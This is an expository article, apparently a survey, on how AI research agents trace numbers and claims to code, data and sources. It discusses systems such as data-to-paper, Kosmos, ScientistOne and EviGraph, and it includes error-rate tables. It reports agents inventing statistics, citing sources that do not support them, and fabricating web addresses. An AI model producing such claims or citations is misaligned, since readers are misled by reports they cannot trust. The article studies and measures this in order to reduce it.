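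*FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with air-quality readings. A scientist multiplies the readings by 1.8 to correct for a badly calibrated sensor, then changes the factor to 1.85 and runs the cell again. The program multiplies the already corrected readings by the new factor, so they end up about 3.3 times the originals instead of 1.85 times. Redrawing the chart doesn't help, because the data in memory are already wrong.

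*Plainbook* (2026) points out that deleting a cell leaves the variables it created in memory, so later cells can go on using values that no remaining code explains. In interviews for *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), some scientists said they had edited a cell and forgotten to run it again, so the output on display came from the old code. When they did run a cell again, the new output overwrote the old one, leaving them nothing to compare it with.

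Jupyter numbers each run of a cell, and *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) notes that rerunning or removing cells can leave gaps in this numbering. A gap is only a reason to look more closely, because most debugging leaves gaps and much of it is harmless.

The reliable test is a clean re-run. The agent clears the memory, runs every cell once from top to bottom, and compares the new outputs with the saved ones. In the wheat example, the clean run would convert the temperatures once and give 4.1, which shows that 7.3 was wrong. The agent should also empty the output folder first, or it could mistake an old results file for a new one.

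Freund and colleagues tested 61 popular notebooks from Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions, all of which ran from top to bottom without an error. Their tool, FlowBook, flagged 203 cells in 48 of the notebooks as unsafe to rerun. For 126 of these cells, a rerun changed something visible. The notebooks' outputs stayed correct until someone reran a flagged cell, but an agent that debugs by trial and error reruns cells constantly.

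The agent could fix the wheat notebook by writing the converted temperatures to a new column, `night_c`, and leaving the original column unchanged. Running the cell twice would then do no harm. An AI agent repaired all 203 flagged cells with small, local edits like this one.

Some notebook programs are designed to prevent the problem. *Plainbook* describes Marimo, which works out which cells depend on which variables, as free of hidden state. Freund and colleagues disagree, because Marimo does not track changes that a cell makes inside an existing table. Marimo could therefore also convert the wheat temperatures twice. Both works present rival tools, but this objection is specific enough for anyone to test. For an agent, one clean re-run before writing is a simpler safeguard, even when it takes an hour.

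### Where the link should lead

The easiest link to make is to a whole notebook, but the reader then has to find the number in it. The notebooks that Freund and colleagues tested had a median of 13 code cells, and the longest had 51. A reader searching the wheat notebook for "4.1" would find nothing, because the saved value is −0.0419.

Linking a number to the cell or line that produced it saves the reader from searching the code. The link needs to include the code version, because inserting one line at the top of the script moves line 21 to line 22, and in the wheat script a link to line 21 would then lead to the wrong calculation. The reader still needs the output file to see the value, because the line only shows how the code calculated it.

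With either link, the model usually types the number into the sentence itself, and it can make a copying mistake. The alternative is for the model to write a placeholder, which a program fills in from the results file:

> Across {trials} field trials, yields were {100 * (1 - exp(night))} per cent lower for each extra degree of average night temperature.

The program inserts the number, so a typing error can't turn it into "41 per cent". If the user corrects the data and the agent runs the script again, the number updates but the words around it stay the same. If the new slope were positive, the sentence would still contain "lower", next to a negative percentage. The model can also choose the wrong placeholder. If it used `day` instead of `night`, the program would insert 2.6 with a working link, and only a check of what the sentence describes would catch the mistake.

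### data-to-paper

Roy Kishony's group at the Technion in Israel built data-to-paper, a system that turns a dataset into a finished manuscript in 17 steps. It inserts some values and types others. *Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024) describes how the links work.

Before the model writes the Results section, the software labels every number in the material. The model must then link each number it writes to the matching label. A program checks that every number has a link and that each link leads to a label in the material. If a check fails, the software sends the model a description of the problem, and the model tries again.

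The model therefore still types ordinary numbers. A program calculates only the derived ones, for which the model writes a formula and a short explanation. For the wheat sentence, it would write something like this, with −0.0419 linked to its label:

```
\num(100 * (1 - exp(-0.0419)), "Converting the slope to a percentage loss")
```

When the software produces the final document, it replaces the formula with 4.1 and lists the formula and its explanation in an appendix called "Notes". The reader can click from 4.1 to the note, then to −0.0419 in a table, then to the output file behind the table, and finally to the lines of code that wrote the file.

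If the model needs a number it doesn't have, it is instructed to write "[unknown]", and the software then abandons the whole run. This is drastic, but a paper with an invented number would be worse than no paper.

The Kishony Lab's web page, *AI Science*, advertises that readers can click any number in a manuscript to trace its origin. But the method Ifargan and colleagues describe covers the Results section, so a number repeated in the abstract may not have gone through the same check.

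The system also keeps logs that let it replay a run and produce the same manuscript. A fresh run gives a different analysis and paper, even on the same data. The replay presumably reuses the model's recorded answers, so it shows how the paper was produced but does not test whether the analysis was right.

Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony (2024) report the error rates in the version published in the journal *NEJM AI*. The group checked each paper by hand, and these are the results for runs without human help:

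| Task | Papers | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question about one of two simple datasets | 10 | Major errors in 2 |
| Repeat a published study of a treatment policy for newborns | 10 | Interpretation errors in 2, which changed the overall conclusions of 1 |
| Repeat a published comparison of ways to predict breathing-tube depth in children | 10 | 90 per cent of papers wrong |
| The same comparison with fewer prediction models | 10 for each of two narrower goals | 10 to 20 per cent of papers wrong |

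A few short comments from a person, usually on the code, were enough to correct the harder analyses. The system ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and current models would probably do better on the same tasks.

These rates provide little evidence about the value of the links, because the group added the links later and produced most of these papers without them, but they do show which errors were common. In the ten papers on the simple datasets, all the tables correctly represented the results of the analysis. One of the two major failures came from a wrong analysis and the other from a wrong interpretation. Linking numbers to code would not have prevented either, though it might have helped a reader find the faulty analysis sooner.

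### PROV-AGENT

data-to-paper follows a planned series of steps, so its builders know in advance where each number will appear. An agent that chooses its own next step needs a more general record. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, extend W3C's PROV vocabulary for this purpose.

The plain PROV record of the wheat report had a single activity, `writing`. PROV-AGENT would record each call to the language model as a separate activity, with the prompt, the response, the model's name and provider, and settings such as temperature (which controls how much the model's answers vary). It would also record each tool call, such as running the regression, with its inputs and outputs and the model calls that informed it. PROV-AGENT also stores where each task ran and how much computing power the task used.

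Most of this recording happens automatically. A programmer adds one line above a function to record its inputs and outputs, and wraps the language model to record prompts and responses.

Souza and colleagues tried it on a workflow that imitates one under development for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, GPT-4o chooses among several scored control options, and its earlier choices influence later ones. If it makes a bad choice at layer 2, a user can search backwards to the prompt and the sensor data, or forwards to the later layers that the choice affected. In the wheat report, a forward search could likewise find every later step that relied on the weather file if that file turned out to be faulty.

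Souza and colleagues call this demonstration preliminary, and they did not measure how often such a search leads to the true cause of an error. They also treat the model's response as showing the reasoning behind its choice, but the recorded response may not reflect what determined that choice.

Two omissions make numbers harder to trace. The first version records only the agent's ID and name, although the design has room for model and tool versions. A reader could see that a regression tool ran, but not which version. The record also typically points to data files stored elsewhere, so if someone overwrites `weather.csv`, the pointer may lead to data the run never used. A stored fingerprint of the file would reveal the change.

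PROV-AGENT also has no category for a claim. The 4.1 would appear somewhere in the text of a response, without its own link to `results.json`. The labels in data-to-paper provide that link, so an agent that used both would record the whole run and let readers trace each number through that record.

### A complete trace to a wrong analysis

Data-to-paper also analyzed a harder dataset, on coronavirus infections among healthcare workers, which came in two files. Without human help, the system merged the files incorrectly or combined the time intervals in a way that distorted the data. Every link from a number in such an analysis back to its code can work even though the code is wrong.

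The same could happen at line 16 of the wheat script, which matches yields to weather by trial number. Suppose the people who compiled the two files numbered the trials independently, so that trial 17 in one file is a different field from trial 17 in the other. Every row would still have a match, the count would still be 212, and the script would run without a warning, but the slope would be meaningless.

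A clean re-run would give −0.0419 again because it would repeat the same mistake. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) cites earlier work noting that people can reproduce incorrect results. With the trace, a reader can find line 16 quickly, but they would have to know how the trials got their numbers to see that the line is wrong.

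## Keeping the links intact across many agents and summaries

When one agent does all the work, it can fairly easily keep the link from a sentence to its source passage or from a number to the script that produced it. Larger systems divide the work among many agents, each a separate run of a language model with its own task. Most of these agents work from each other's summaries and never read the original papers and files. A finding may be rewritten several times before it reaches the report, and each time a model can drop the citation or change the claim while keeping the citation.

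### How a summary breaks a link

Suppose three agents handle the greenhouse passage on wheat. A searcher summarises the paper. A researcher combines that summary with others into notes. An orchestrator, which assigns tasks to the other agents, then writes the report from the notes. In this invented example, the text changes as follows:

| Stage | Text | Citation |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | Night temperatures above 20 °C shortened grain filling in all six wheat varieties, by four to seven days. | |
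| Searcher | Nights above 20 °C shortened grain filling in wheat by four to seven days. | Greenhouse study |
| Researcher | Warm nights shorten grain filling in wheat, and so does dry soil. | Greenhouse study, drought study |
| Orchestrator | Warm nights and dry soil both shorten grain filling in wheat. | Greenhouse study |

The remaining citation leads to a real paper on the right subject, but that paper contains nothing about dry soil. The drought study and the 20 °C threshold have both disappeared. A program that only looked for a citation, or for words shared with the source, would find nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues make the same point about agents in general, and they consider reliably tracing single claims through long runs an open problem.

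*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorts such changes by estimating whether each version of a claim entails the other. One version entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. The versions are equivalent if each entails the other. The agent has expanded the claim if only the new version entails the original, and contracted it if only the original entails the new version. If neither entails the other, the claim has drifted. Contradictions have a separate label.

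The searcher's summary is a contraction, and the passage still supports it. An expanded claim needs another source for whatever the agent added. Dropping a qualification is harder to classify because it makes the claim shorter but also broader. "Warm nights shorten grain filling in every variety" doesn't follow from a study of six varieties above 20 °C, so under the test it would count as drift.

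### How small losses add up

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* also measures the share of claims whose provenance stays intact through each stage. One requirement is that the agent reports the same source it received. Because the measure covers one stage at a time, the final result can still be poor even if every stage scores well.

If each hand-off preserves a claim and its citation with probability *p*, and errors are independent, a share *pⁿ* of the claims survives *n* hand-offs with their citations.

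| Preserved at each hand-off | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |

The risk of error is higher for a conclusion that combines several findings. If it depends on three findings, and each goes through three hand-offs with a 95 per cent chance of staying intact at each one, all three arrive intact in 0.95⁹, or 63 per cent, of cases. Even then, the agent's reasoning could be wrong.

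Real errors are not independent, because a confusing passage may mislead several agents, and an agent that returns to the source may restore what another lost. If the same 5 per cent of claims failed at every hand-off, 95 per cent would survive no matter how long the chain was.

A common precaution is to give each piece of evidence an identifier as soon as an agent extracts it. In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), reader agents return snippets with identifiers in square brackets, and a writer agent turns these into one bibliography. Copying a short identifier is easier than rewriting a reference, and a program can check that the identifier exists. But the identifier stays the same when the sentence next to it changes, so it protects against lost citations much better than against claims that drift from their sources.

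### Kosmos and its shared world model

Kosmos has to keep track of far more than three agents. Edison Scientific launched it in November 2025 as the successor to a system called Robin. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe how a scientist supplies a research objective and a dataset, and the system then works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle Kosmos starts up to ten tasks in parallel, some for a data analysis agent and others for a literature search agent.

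A rollout is one run of one agent on one assigned task. An average Kosmos run has 166 analysis rollouts and 36 literature rollouts, which together execute 42,000 lines of code and process 1,500 papers. After each cycle, Kosmos adds summaries of the results to a shared store called the world model, then queries it to propose the next tasks. Once Kosmos judges the objective complete, it writes three or four reports.

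In AI, a "world model" usually predicts the effects of actions, and White and colleagues describe the one in Kosmos as the agent's predictions of how experiments will turn out. It also serves as shared memory, which matters more for tracing claims. A regression from cycle 2 influences the plans for cycle 15 through a summary, so the link to its notebook survives only if the summary keeps an identifier for the rollout that ran it. Mitchener and colleagues label the rollouts behind their own figures this way, with codes such as "r2" and "r11".

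Each statement and figure in a Kosmos report cites either a publication or a Jupyter notebook. In *Kosmos*, the company's announcement, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) go further and promise that readers can trace every conclusion to the "specific lines of code" or "specific passages" that inspired it. An analysis rollout averages about 250 lines of code (42,000 divided by 166), so a reader with a link to a notebook may still have to search for the relevant lines. A citation also can't show that a source inspired a conclusion, because a system can cite a source it never used.

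Most of what Kosmos does in a run probably never appears as a citation. According to Mitchener and colleagues, an average report contains three or four accounts of discoveries, each with 25 claims drawn from a total of eight or nine rollouts. Even without overlap, that is at most 36 rollouts out of about 200. Suppose one wheat rollout found that warm nights reduce yields, while four others defined a warm night differently and found nothing. A report could cite only the first, and all its links would still work. Rodriques and Hinks say they often run Kosmos several times on the same objective, and that longer runs are more likely to pursue chance correlations. A reader should therefore ask for a list of all the rollouts, including those from other runs.

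People can also be part of the chain. For a discovery about Alzheimer's disease, Kosmos ran for 35 cycles, but the team found the account from cycle 8 more coherent. They wrote new titles and summaries based on it, and generated the final report from these and the rollouts of all 35 cycles. Mitchener and colleagues disclose this, and the approach seems reasonable. But a reader who followed only the links to notebooks would not learn that people had chosen and rewritten the findings.

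### What the Kosmos accuracy study measured

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative and asked expert scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Matching count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
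| Synthesis, or interpretation of results | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All statements | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The experts checked statements about data analysis by writing their own Python code, and could accept a statement even if the exact numbers differed. They checked statements about the literature by running their own searches. They did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited, and were told not to look through the linked citations. This is a good way to test accuracy, since an expert who started from the agent's code might repeat its mistakes. But it means the study did not test the links, so a statement could count as accurate even if its link led to an unrelated notebook.

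Testing the links could have helped explain one refuted statement. Kosmos had reported a very strong negative correlation in mice kept at normal body temperature. The expert found only a weak, nonsignificant one and suspected that the agent had mixed up the values for some of the mice. Opening the notebook would have been the obvious way to check. In a separate exercise, academic groups could open the linked rollouts, but the questions they answered were about the value, depth and novelty of the findings.

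The result for synthesis is the most worrying, but it is imprecise because it is based on only 19 statements. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 77 per cent. The test was also lenient, because an interpretation passed if it was reasonable assuming the results it relied on were correct. If an interpretation relies on two analysis results, each with an 85.5 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that both results and the interpretation are sound is 0.855 × 0.855 × 0.579, or about 42 per cent.

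Rodriques and Hinks present 79.4 per cent as the share of Kosmos's "conclusions" that are accurate. Most of the 102 statements were single analysis results or facts from papers. Among the sentences that most people would call conclusions, 57.9 per cent were accurate. Mitchener and colleagues attribute this low score to Kosmos's tendency to confuse statistical significance with scientific value. This suggests that a reader of the wheat report with little time should start with the third sentence, which connects the passage to the regression.

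These figures also describe a version of Kosmos that Edison has since changed. In May 2026, White and colleagues contrasted "Legacy Kosmos", which took one prompt and worked alone, with a persistent agent that discusses the work with the user and calls on subagents. Each subagent has its own sandbox, but they share a file system, so an agent can open another agent's files rather than rely on a summary. This should help keep the links intact. But users can ask Kosmos to reorganise its files, which would break links that depend on a file's location unless the system updated them. White and colleagues do not explain how the new version cites its statements.

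### ScientistOne and the Chain-of-Evidence standard

ScientistOne, a research agent from Google Cloud, attaches evidence to claims while it is still planning the paper. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a standard called Chain-of-Evidence that requires every claim to have a recorded chain ending in a source. Google now calls the system the Science One Framework. Its announcement, *Science One Framework* (Meng and Pfister, 2026), divides the standard into completeness (every claim has a chain) and correctness (the chain supports the claim).

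The standard covers four types of claim, which fit most of the wheat report:

| Claim type | Where the chain has to lead | Wheat example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A real work whose content matches the description | Warm nights shorten grain filling |
| Numerical | A recorded output, such as a line in a log | Yields were 4.1 per cent lower per degree |
| Methodological | The code that carries out the method | The analysis fits a line to the logarithm of yield |
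| Conclusion | Other claims, through reasoning that a reader can check | Shorter grain filling accounts for much of the loss |

Before it writes anything, ScientistOne retrieves papers, processes up to 100 of them in full, and develops and tests solutions to the research problem. In the Conceive stage, a model turns the resulting brief, logs, scores and code into an outline of the argument. Every factual claim in this outline carries an evidence tag, which binds it to one artifact or reference. For the yield figure, the tag might look like this:

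```
Yields were 4.1 per cent lower for each extra degree of
average night temperature. {source: "experimental_log.md:118"}
```

In the Ground stage, fixed rules check the tags without using a language model. Every tagged artifact must exist, and the reported score must match the score of the best run. Results for competing methods must come from the literature brief or carry the label "ESTIMATED". In the Critic stage, a model looks for contradictions, exaggerated claims, missing comparisons and other faults that a lookup can't find. This is the stage most likely to catch that the warm-night trials were also the dry ones. In the Resolve stage, a model rewrites the outline to address the problems from both earlier stages and drops the claims it can't support. The three stages repeat until the problems are gone or the outline stops improving.

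The Compose stage turns the outline into a paper, one section at a time. The writing model receives the verified numbers along with the outline, so it doesn't have to find sources for its sentences afterwards. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that this further rewrite can introduce new errors through paraphrasing, rounding or misplaced citations. A Claim Verifier therefore checks the draft again. It compares numbers with the evaluation logs and methods with the experiment logs. It also checks citations against the bibliography, and a model judges whether the cited paper's abstract supports the sentence. A last pass corrects or removes the sentences that failed.

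An abstract is a weak basis for checking a citation, because details such as the 20 °C threshold are often only in the body of a paper. The verifier also has no separate check for conclusions, so checking them is largely up to the Critic. Meng and colleagues list both citation support and conclusions among the harder open problems. This gap is serious because interpretation was also what Kosmos did worst.

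Numerical claims did much better, with 627 of 639 (98.1 per cent) across 15 papers matching the log line in their tag. Meng and colleagues inspected the other 12 and found at most four real mismatches. Most of the rest were mistakes by the checking program, such as treating the "80GB" in a graphics processor's name as an experimental result. However, the check accepts any number within 5 per cent of the logged value, so it would pass a claim of 4.2 when the log contained 4.1, even though 4.2 is the wrong conversion of the slope.

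The last pass also strips every evidence tag from the final paper. Someone with the run's files can still follow the chains, but a reader who has only the paper gets ordinary citations and numbers with no links. The tags are worth keeping for readers. ScientistOne could turn them into clickable links, as data-to-paper does with its labels, or publish the tagged draft alongside the paper.

Google's announcement, published under the names of two researchers, Meng and Pfister, shows how a summary can change a finding. They write that competing systems often described sophisticated algorithms, such as "hybrid neuro-symbolic solvers", when their code was a simple heuristic. In the paper, however, that phrase comes from a manuscript by Google's own system, ScientistOne, the only one of its manuscripts that failed the audit's comparison of method and code. Meng and Pfister may have had another manuscript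 in mind.

### EviGraph and repairs to a chain

A tag connects one claim to one artifact, but it does not show which other claims have to change if that artifact turns out to be wrong. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EviGraph*, store these dependencies in a graph that the agent consults and updates as it works. The graph has six types of node and five types of relation. For the yield figure, a chain through it could look like this:

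```
Problem      How do warm nights affect the wheat harvest?
   identifies
Gap          No estimate of the loss per degree in field trials
   motivates
Hypothesis   Yields fall as average night temperature rises
   tested-by
Experiment   analysis.py, run on 212 trials
   produces
Finding      A slope of -0.0419 for night temperature
   supports
Claim        Yields were 4.1 per cent lower per extra degree
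```

A model inspects the graph for weak nodes, such as an experiment that doesn't test its hypothesis or a finding that doesn't match the logs. If the model found that the script had converted the temperatures twice, the agent would repair the experiment, then regenerate the finding, and then the claim. This avoids RARR's problem, where correcting one sentence left the statements that depended on it unchanged. EviGraph saves a copy of the graph after each repair. If a set of repairs creates more weak nodes than it removes, or breaks a valid chain, the agent goes back to the best saved version. The agent starts writing only when every claim it intends to keep has a valid chain.

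Ren and colleagues describe a run on classifying short texts. The gap in earlier work concerned overcomplicated classifiers, but the hypothesis was about attention patterns inside a language model. The experiment ran without an error, so an agent that only checked whether each stage had finished would have carried on. EviGraph detected the mismatch and regenerated the hypothesis, experiment, finding and claim. The saved versions help readers here too, because the final graph alone would suggest that the agent had started with the repaired hypothesis.

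The design has limits that matter for the wheat report. Every claim in the graph has to depend on an experiment the agent ran, so the grain-filling sentence, which comes from a paper, would not have a chain of its own. The graph also has no relation for a finding that contradicts a claim.

Ren and colleagues compared EviGraph with two other research agents, using the same language model for all three. They measured the share of claims in the finished papers that the run's evidence supported, and the share of reported experimental values that matched the execution records.

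| System | Supported claims | Matching values |
|---|---|---|
| EviGraph | 37.85% | 87.73% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 27% | 53% |
| NanoResearch | 14.4% | 96.15% |

NanoResearch did best on numbers but worst on claims, so correct numbers evidently don't guarantee that the sentences around them are justified. EviGraph's 37.85 per cent is the best of the three, but it is surprisingly low for a system that starts writing only when every claim in its graph has a valid chain. Ren and colleagues argue that the measure is conservative, because a model extracts the claims from the paper and includes vague ones that are hard to trace. That probably explains part of the gap, but the writing model probably also adds claims that were never in the graph. Ren and colleagues did not test the system with individual parts removed, so it is unclear how much the graph contributes.

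### Finding the agent at fault

A developer can't tell from a low score on a finished report which agent to fix. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) introduced a method that compares each agent's output with the inputs that agent received, rather than with the original sources. If an agent faithfully repeats a false note, the method attributes the error to whichever agent wrote the note.

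A language model, GPT-5 mini, first extracts every piece of the input that supports a sentence. It then checks whether those pieces had citations, and whether the sentence carries the ones it needs. A sentence can fail in four ways:

| Error | What went wrong | Wheat example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The inputs do not fully support the sentence | The orchestrator adds that irrigation cancels the effect |
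| Uncited input reliance | The sentence depends on input that had no citation | The notes mention dry soil without a source, and the orchestrator repeats it |
| Uncited output | The inputs had citations, but the sentence has none | The orchestrator drops both studies |
| Insufficient citations | The sentence lacks some of the citations it needs | The orchestrator keeps only the greenhouse study |

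Hirsch and colleagues applied the test to three open-source systems that write long reports from web searches. They used 20 research questions and aimed for about 200 sentences or snippets per agent, though some agents had fewer. These are the shares with a mistake:

| Agent | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, copied snippets | 3.8% | 6.4% | |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
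| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter, which writes chapters | | 61.6% | |
| Planner | 22.0% | | |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The most reliable agents summarise or copy from one document at a time. AI-Q's searcher does badly when it summarises all the results of a search together, while MS-Agent's, which summarises each document separately, makes almost no mistakes. Combining sources therefore seems to do more damage than shortening them, although the systems also use different models.

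Most of these rates are far worse than those in the invented calculation, but multiplying them would be too pessimistic. The success rates for AI-Q's searcher summaries, researcher and orchestrator multiply to about 8 per cent, yet 58.7 per cent of the sentences that needed citations in AI-Q's reports had adequate ones. The report uses only part of what the agents write, and the orchestrator may also skip some of the weaker notes. The share of these sentences with adequate citations was 28.5 per cent for MS-Agent and 7.1 per cent for TrajectoryKit.

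To find where the errors in a finished report came from, Hirsch and colleagues start with a faulty sentence and work backwards through the agents until one fails the test. In AI-Q, 84.7 per cent of the errors were traced to the orchestrator, even though its own error rate was fairly low. The figure was 52.6 per cent in MS-Agent and 100 per cent in TrajectoryKit. This is partly because the orchestrator's sentences go straight into the report, while many of the researcher agent's mistakes never reach it. The method also favours this result, because it begins with the last agent to write and stops at the first faulty one. If the researcher agent invented a claim and the orchestrator then lost its citation, the error would be attributed only to the orchestrator.

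The systems also made different kinds of error. About 31 per cent of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, compared with 11 per cent in MS-Agent's and 95 per cent in TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and cited a source that did not contain it. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that its small language model was the cause, but they did not test this by running the same system with different models. MS-Agent sometimes cited the identifier of a reporter's note instead of a source document, so a reader who follows the citation finds another summary.

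The automatic test matched human classifications for only 76 per cent of 50 AI-Q sentences checked by hand. Small differences between agents therefore mean little, but the gap between 0.9 and 61.6 per cent in MS-Agent is too large to dismiss.

Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. In one, they replaced the researcher's notes with the original snippets from the pages those notes cited. In the other, they instructed the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. The share of adequately cited sentences rose from 64.5 per cent to 69.7 per cent with the snippets and 69.6 per cent with the instruction. The standard errors are between three and four points, so these gains of about five points are promising but not certain. Citation precision, the share of citations that help to support their sentence, rose from 87.6 per cent to 94.1 per cent with the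 snippets and 91.0 per cent with the instruction. Neither change noticeably affected the quality of the reports.

In the wheat example, the snippets would keep the 20 °C threshold, as Scholar QA's quotations do, and the orchestrator would receive the drought study as a separate extract. The instruction would not restore the threshold, because the researcher had already removed it from the notes.

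## Checking that references exist and support the sentences that cite them

A checker has to establish that a sentence is faulty before tracing it back through a chain of agents, as Hirsch and colleagues do. For a citation, this means checking whether the cited work exists and then whether it supports the sentence. A short program can do most of the first check, but the second takes judgement, and published error rates differ widely depending on who or what does the judging and what they count.

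### Looking up a reference

Suppose the wheat report cites its greenhouse study as "Marsh, 2016, *Night temperature and grain filling in wheat*" and gives a DOI. A program looks up the DOI in a catalogue such as Crossref and compares the record's title, authors and year with those in the reference.

| What the catalogue returns | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The same title, authors and year | The reference is real | Go on to the support check |
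| The same title and authors, but 2015 | An earlier online version | Accept it and correct the year |
| The same title, but other authors | A partly invented reference, or two papers with one title | Search a second catalogue |
| A paper on bridge design | The DOI belongs to another work | Search by title |
| Nothing | A typing error or an invented reference | Search by title and author |

Catalogues lack many books, theses and government reports, so a person should look for a missing work before calling it invented.

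A checker that only tests whether an identifier works will miss some invented references. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, describe an early test in which ChatGPT gave five medical references with invented titles and PubMed numbers that led to unrelated papers. They also summarise Ansari's study of 100 fabricated citations in papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Of these citations, 66 were complete inventions, 27 had some details altered, and four had hijacked identifiers. Rao and colleagues claim that testing web addresses would catch every kind of fabrication. That seems wrong for hijacked identifiers, which can lead to a working page about something else, so a checker must also compare the record with the reference.

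Peer review often misses such references. An audit by Sakai and colleagues found them in 0.28 per cent of papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and in 2.59 per cent a year later. Automatic checkers help, but they can be less accurate on real cases than on test data. CiteAudit, for example, was 97 per cent accurate on references generated for testing and 90 per cent on real cases.

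### Invented web addresses

Deep research agents are research agents, many of them commercial services, that search the web repeatedly and write a long report. They mostly cite web addresses, which a program can test by requesting the page. Rao and colleagues did this for the answers that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had given to a set of 100 research questions. When a page failed to open, they looked for a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If there was a copy, they counted the address as stale, meaning that a real page had gone offline. If there was none, they counted it as hallucinated. These are the results for seven of the ten:

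| System | Addresses | Did not open | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |

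The two deep research agents together hallucinated 10.7 per cent of their web addresses, compared with 4.8 per cent for the eight models that only had a search tool. However, Gemini's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the agents' addresses, and OpenAI's agent did better than the average search model. The data therefore show a problem with Gemini's agent, but give little support to Rao and colleagues' conclusion that deep research agents in general hallucinate more.

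Four OpenAI search models, including the two in the table, had no stale addresses. None of their failed addresses had an archived copy, which suggests that these models sometimes made up an address instead of copying one from a search result. However, GPT-4.1 had only 18 failed addresses. Rao and colleagues suggest restricting agents to addresses of pages they have visited. Software can enforce this by having the model cite a short identifier and then filling in the address.

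They also describe their rates as lower bounds, partly because they did not count pages that refused automated requests as failures. But when they reopened a sample of these pages in a real browser, 99.7 per cent still existed, so this choice hid almost no failures. Counting real pages that have gone offline and were never archived as hallucinated also raises the rates. The figures are better read as estimates that could be too high or too low.

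To compare fields, Rao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions from ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions by experts in 32 fields. They collected 168,021 web addresses from the search results that each provider returned, so some may never have appeared as citations in an answer. Of these addresses, 8.2 per cent did not open. The rate ranged from 5.4 per cent in business to 11.4 per cent in theology. In medicine it was 10.8 per cent, mostly because Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate was 17.4 per cent. Rao and colleagues call medicine "consistently problematic" for all three models, but GPT-5.1's rate there was 7.1 per cent, below its own average of 8.5. These figures include pages that once existed, and health organisations often reorganise their websites.

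SourceCheckup, an automated test of medical citations by Wu and colleagues (2025), found a much larger problem in models without web access. According to Rao and colleagues, only 40 to 70 per cent of the web addresses those models gave were valid. Models that retrieved documents did not invent addresses in that test, but the results above show that a search tool doesn't always prevent models from inventing them.

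Correction worked well for capable models. Rao and colleagues wrote a program, urlhealth, that a model can call to test its web addresses and replace any that fail before it answers. On 435 ExpertQA questions, the share of addresses that failed fell from 16.0 to 0.6 per cent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9 to 0.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, kept generating addresses that had already failed the test, and 7.5 per cent of the addresses in its final answers still failed.

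The tool could not classify 10 to 20 per cent of addresses, often because a site blocked it. In a sample of these, about one in nine were dead. A bigger limitation is that the tool tests only whether a page opens. If a model replaces a dead address with any live page on the same subject, the model's score improves even if the new page doesn't support the sentence.

### From a sentence to a judgement

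To check support, a program or a person splits the report into claims, fetches the evidence cited for each one, and judges whether the claim follows from it.

The way a checker divides sentences into claims affects the score. Consider the sentence "Nights above 20 °C shortened grain filling by four to seven days and cut yields by a tenth." Suppose the cited passage supports the part about grain filling but has no figures for yield. Checked as one claim, the sentence fails. If the checker splits it in two, the claim about grain filling passes and only the claim about yield fails. Each claim also has to make sense by itself, as in the AIS test, so the verifier in *DeepFact* (2026) processes the whole report to find the context of each claim.

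The best evidence is a saved copy of the passage the model received, because web pages change. Most outside checkers don't have this copy and must download the page again. The judge then decides whether the passage supports the claim. The judge may be a person, a language model (an LLM judge), or a smaller model trained to recognise entailment.

### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known way of turning these judgements into scores, as part of ALCE, a benchmark built from three sets of questions. Citation recall is the share of sentences that are fully supported by their citations, and citation precision is the share of citations that help to support those sentences.

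In the formal version, *C* is the set of passages cited for sentence *s*, and *c* is one of them. The function φ equals 1 if the passages entail the sentence and 0 if they don't.

```
recall(s)    = 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1
             = 0 otherwise

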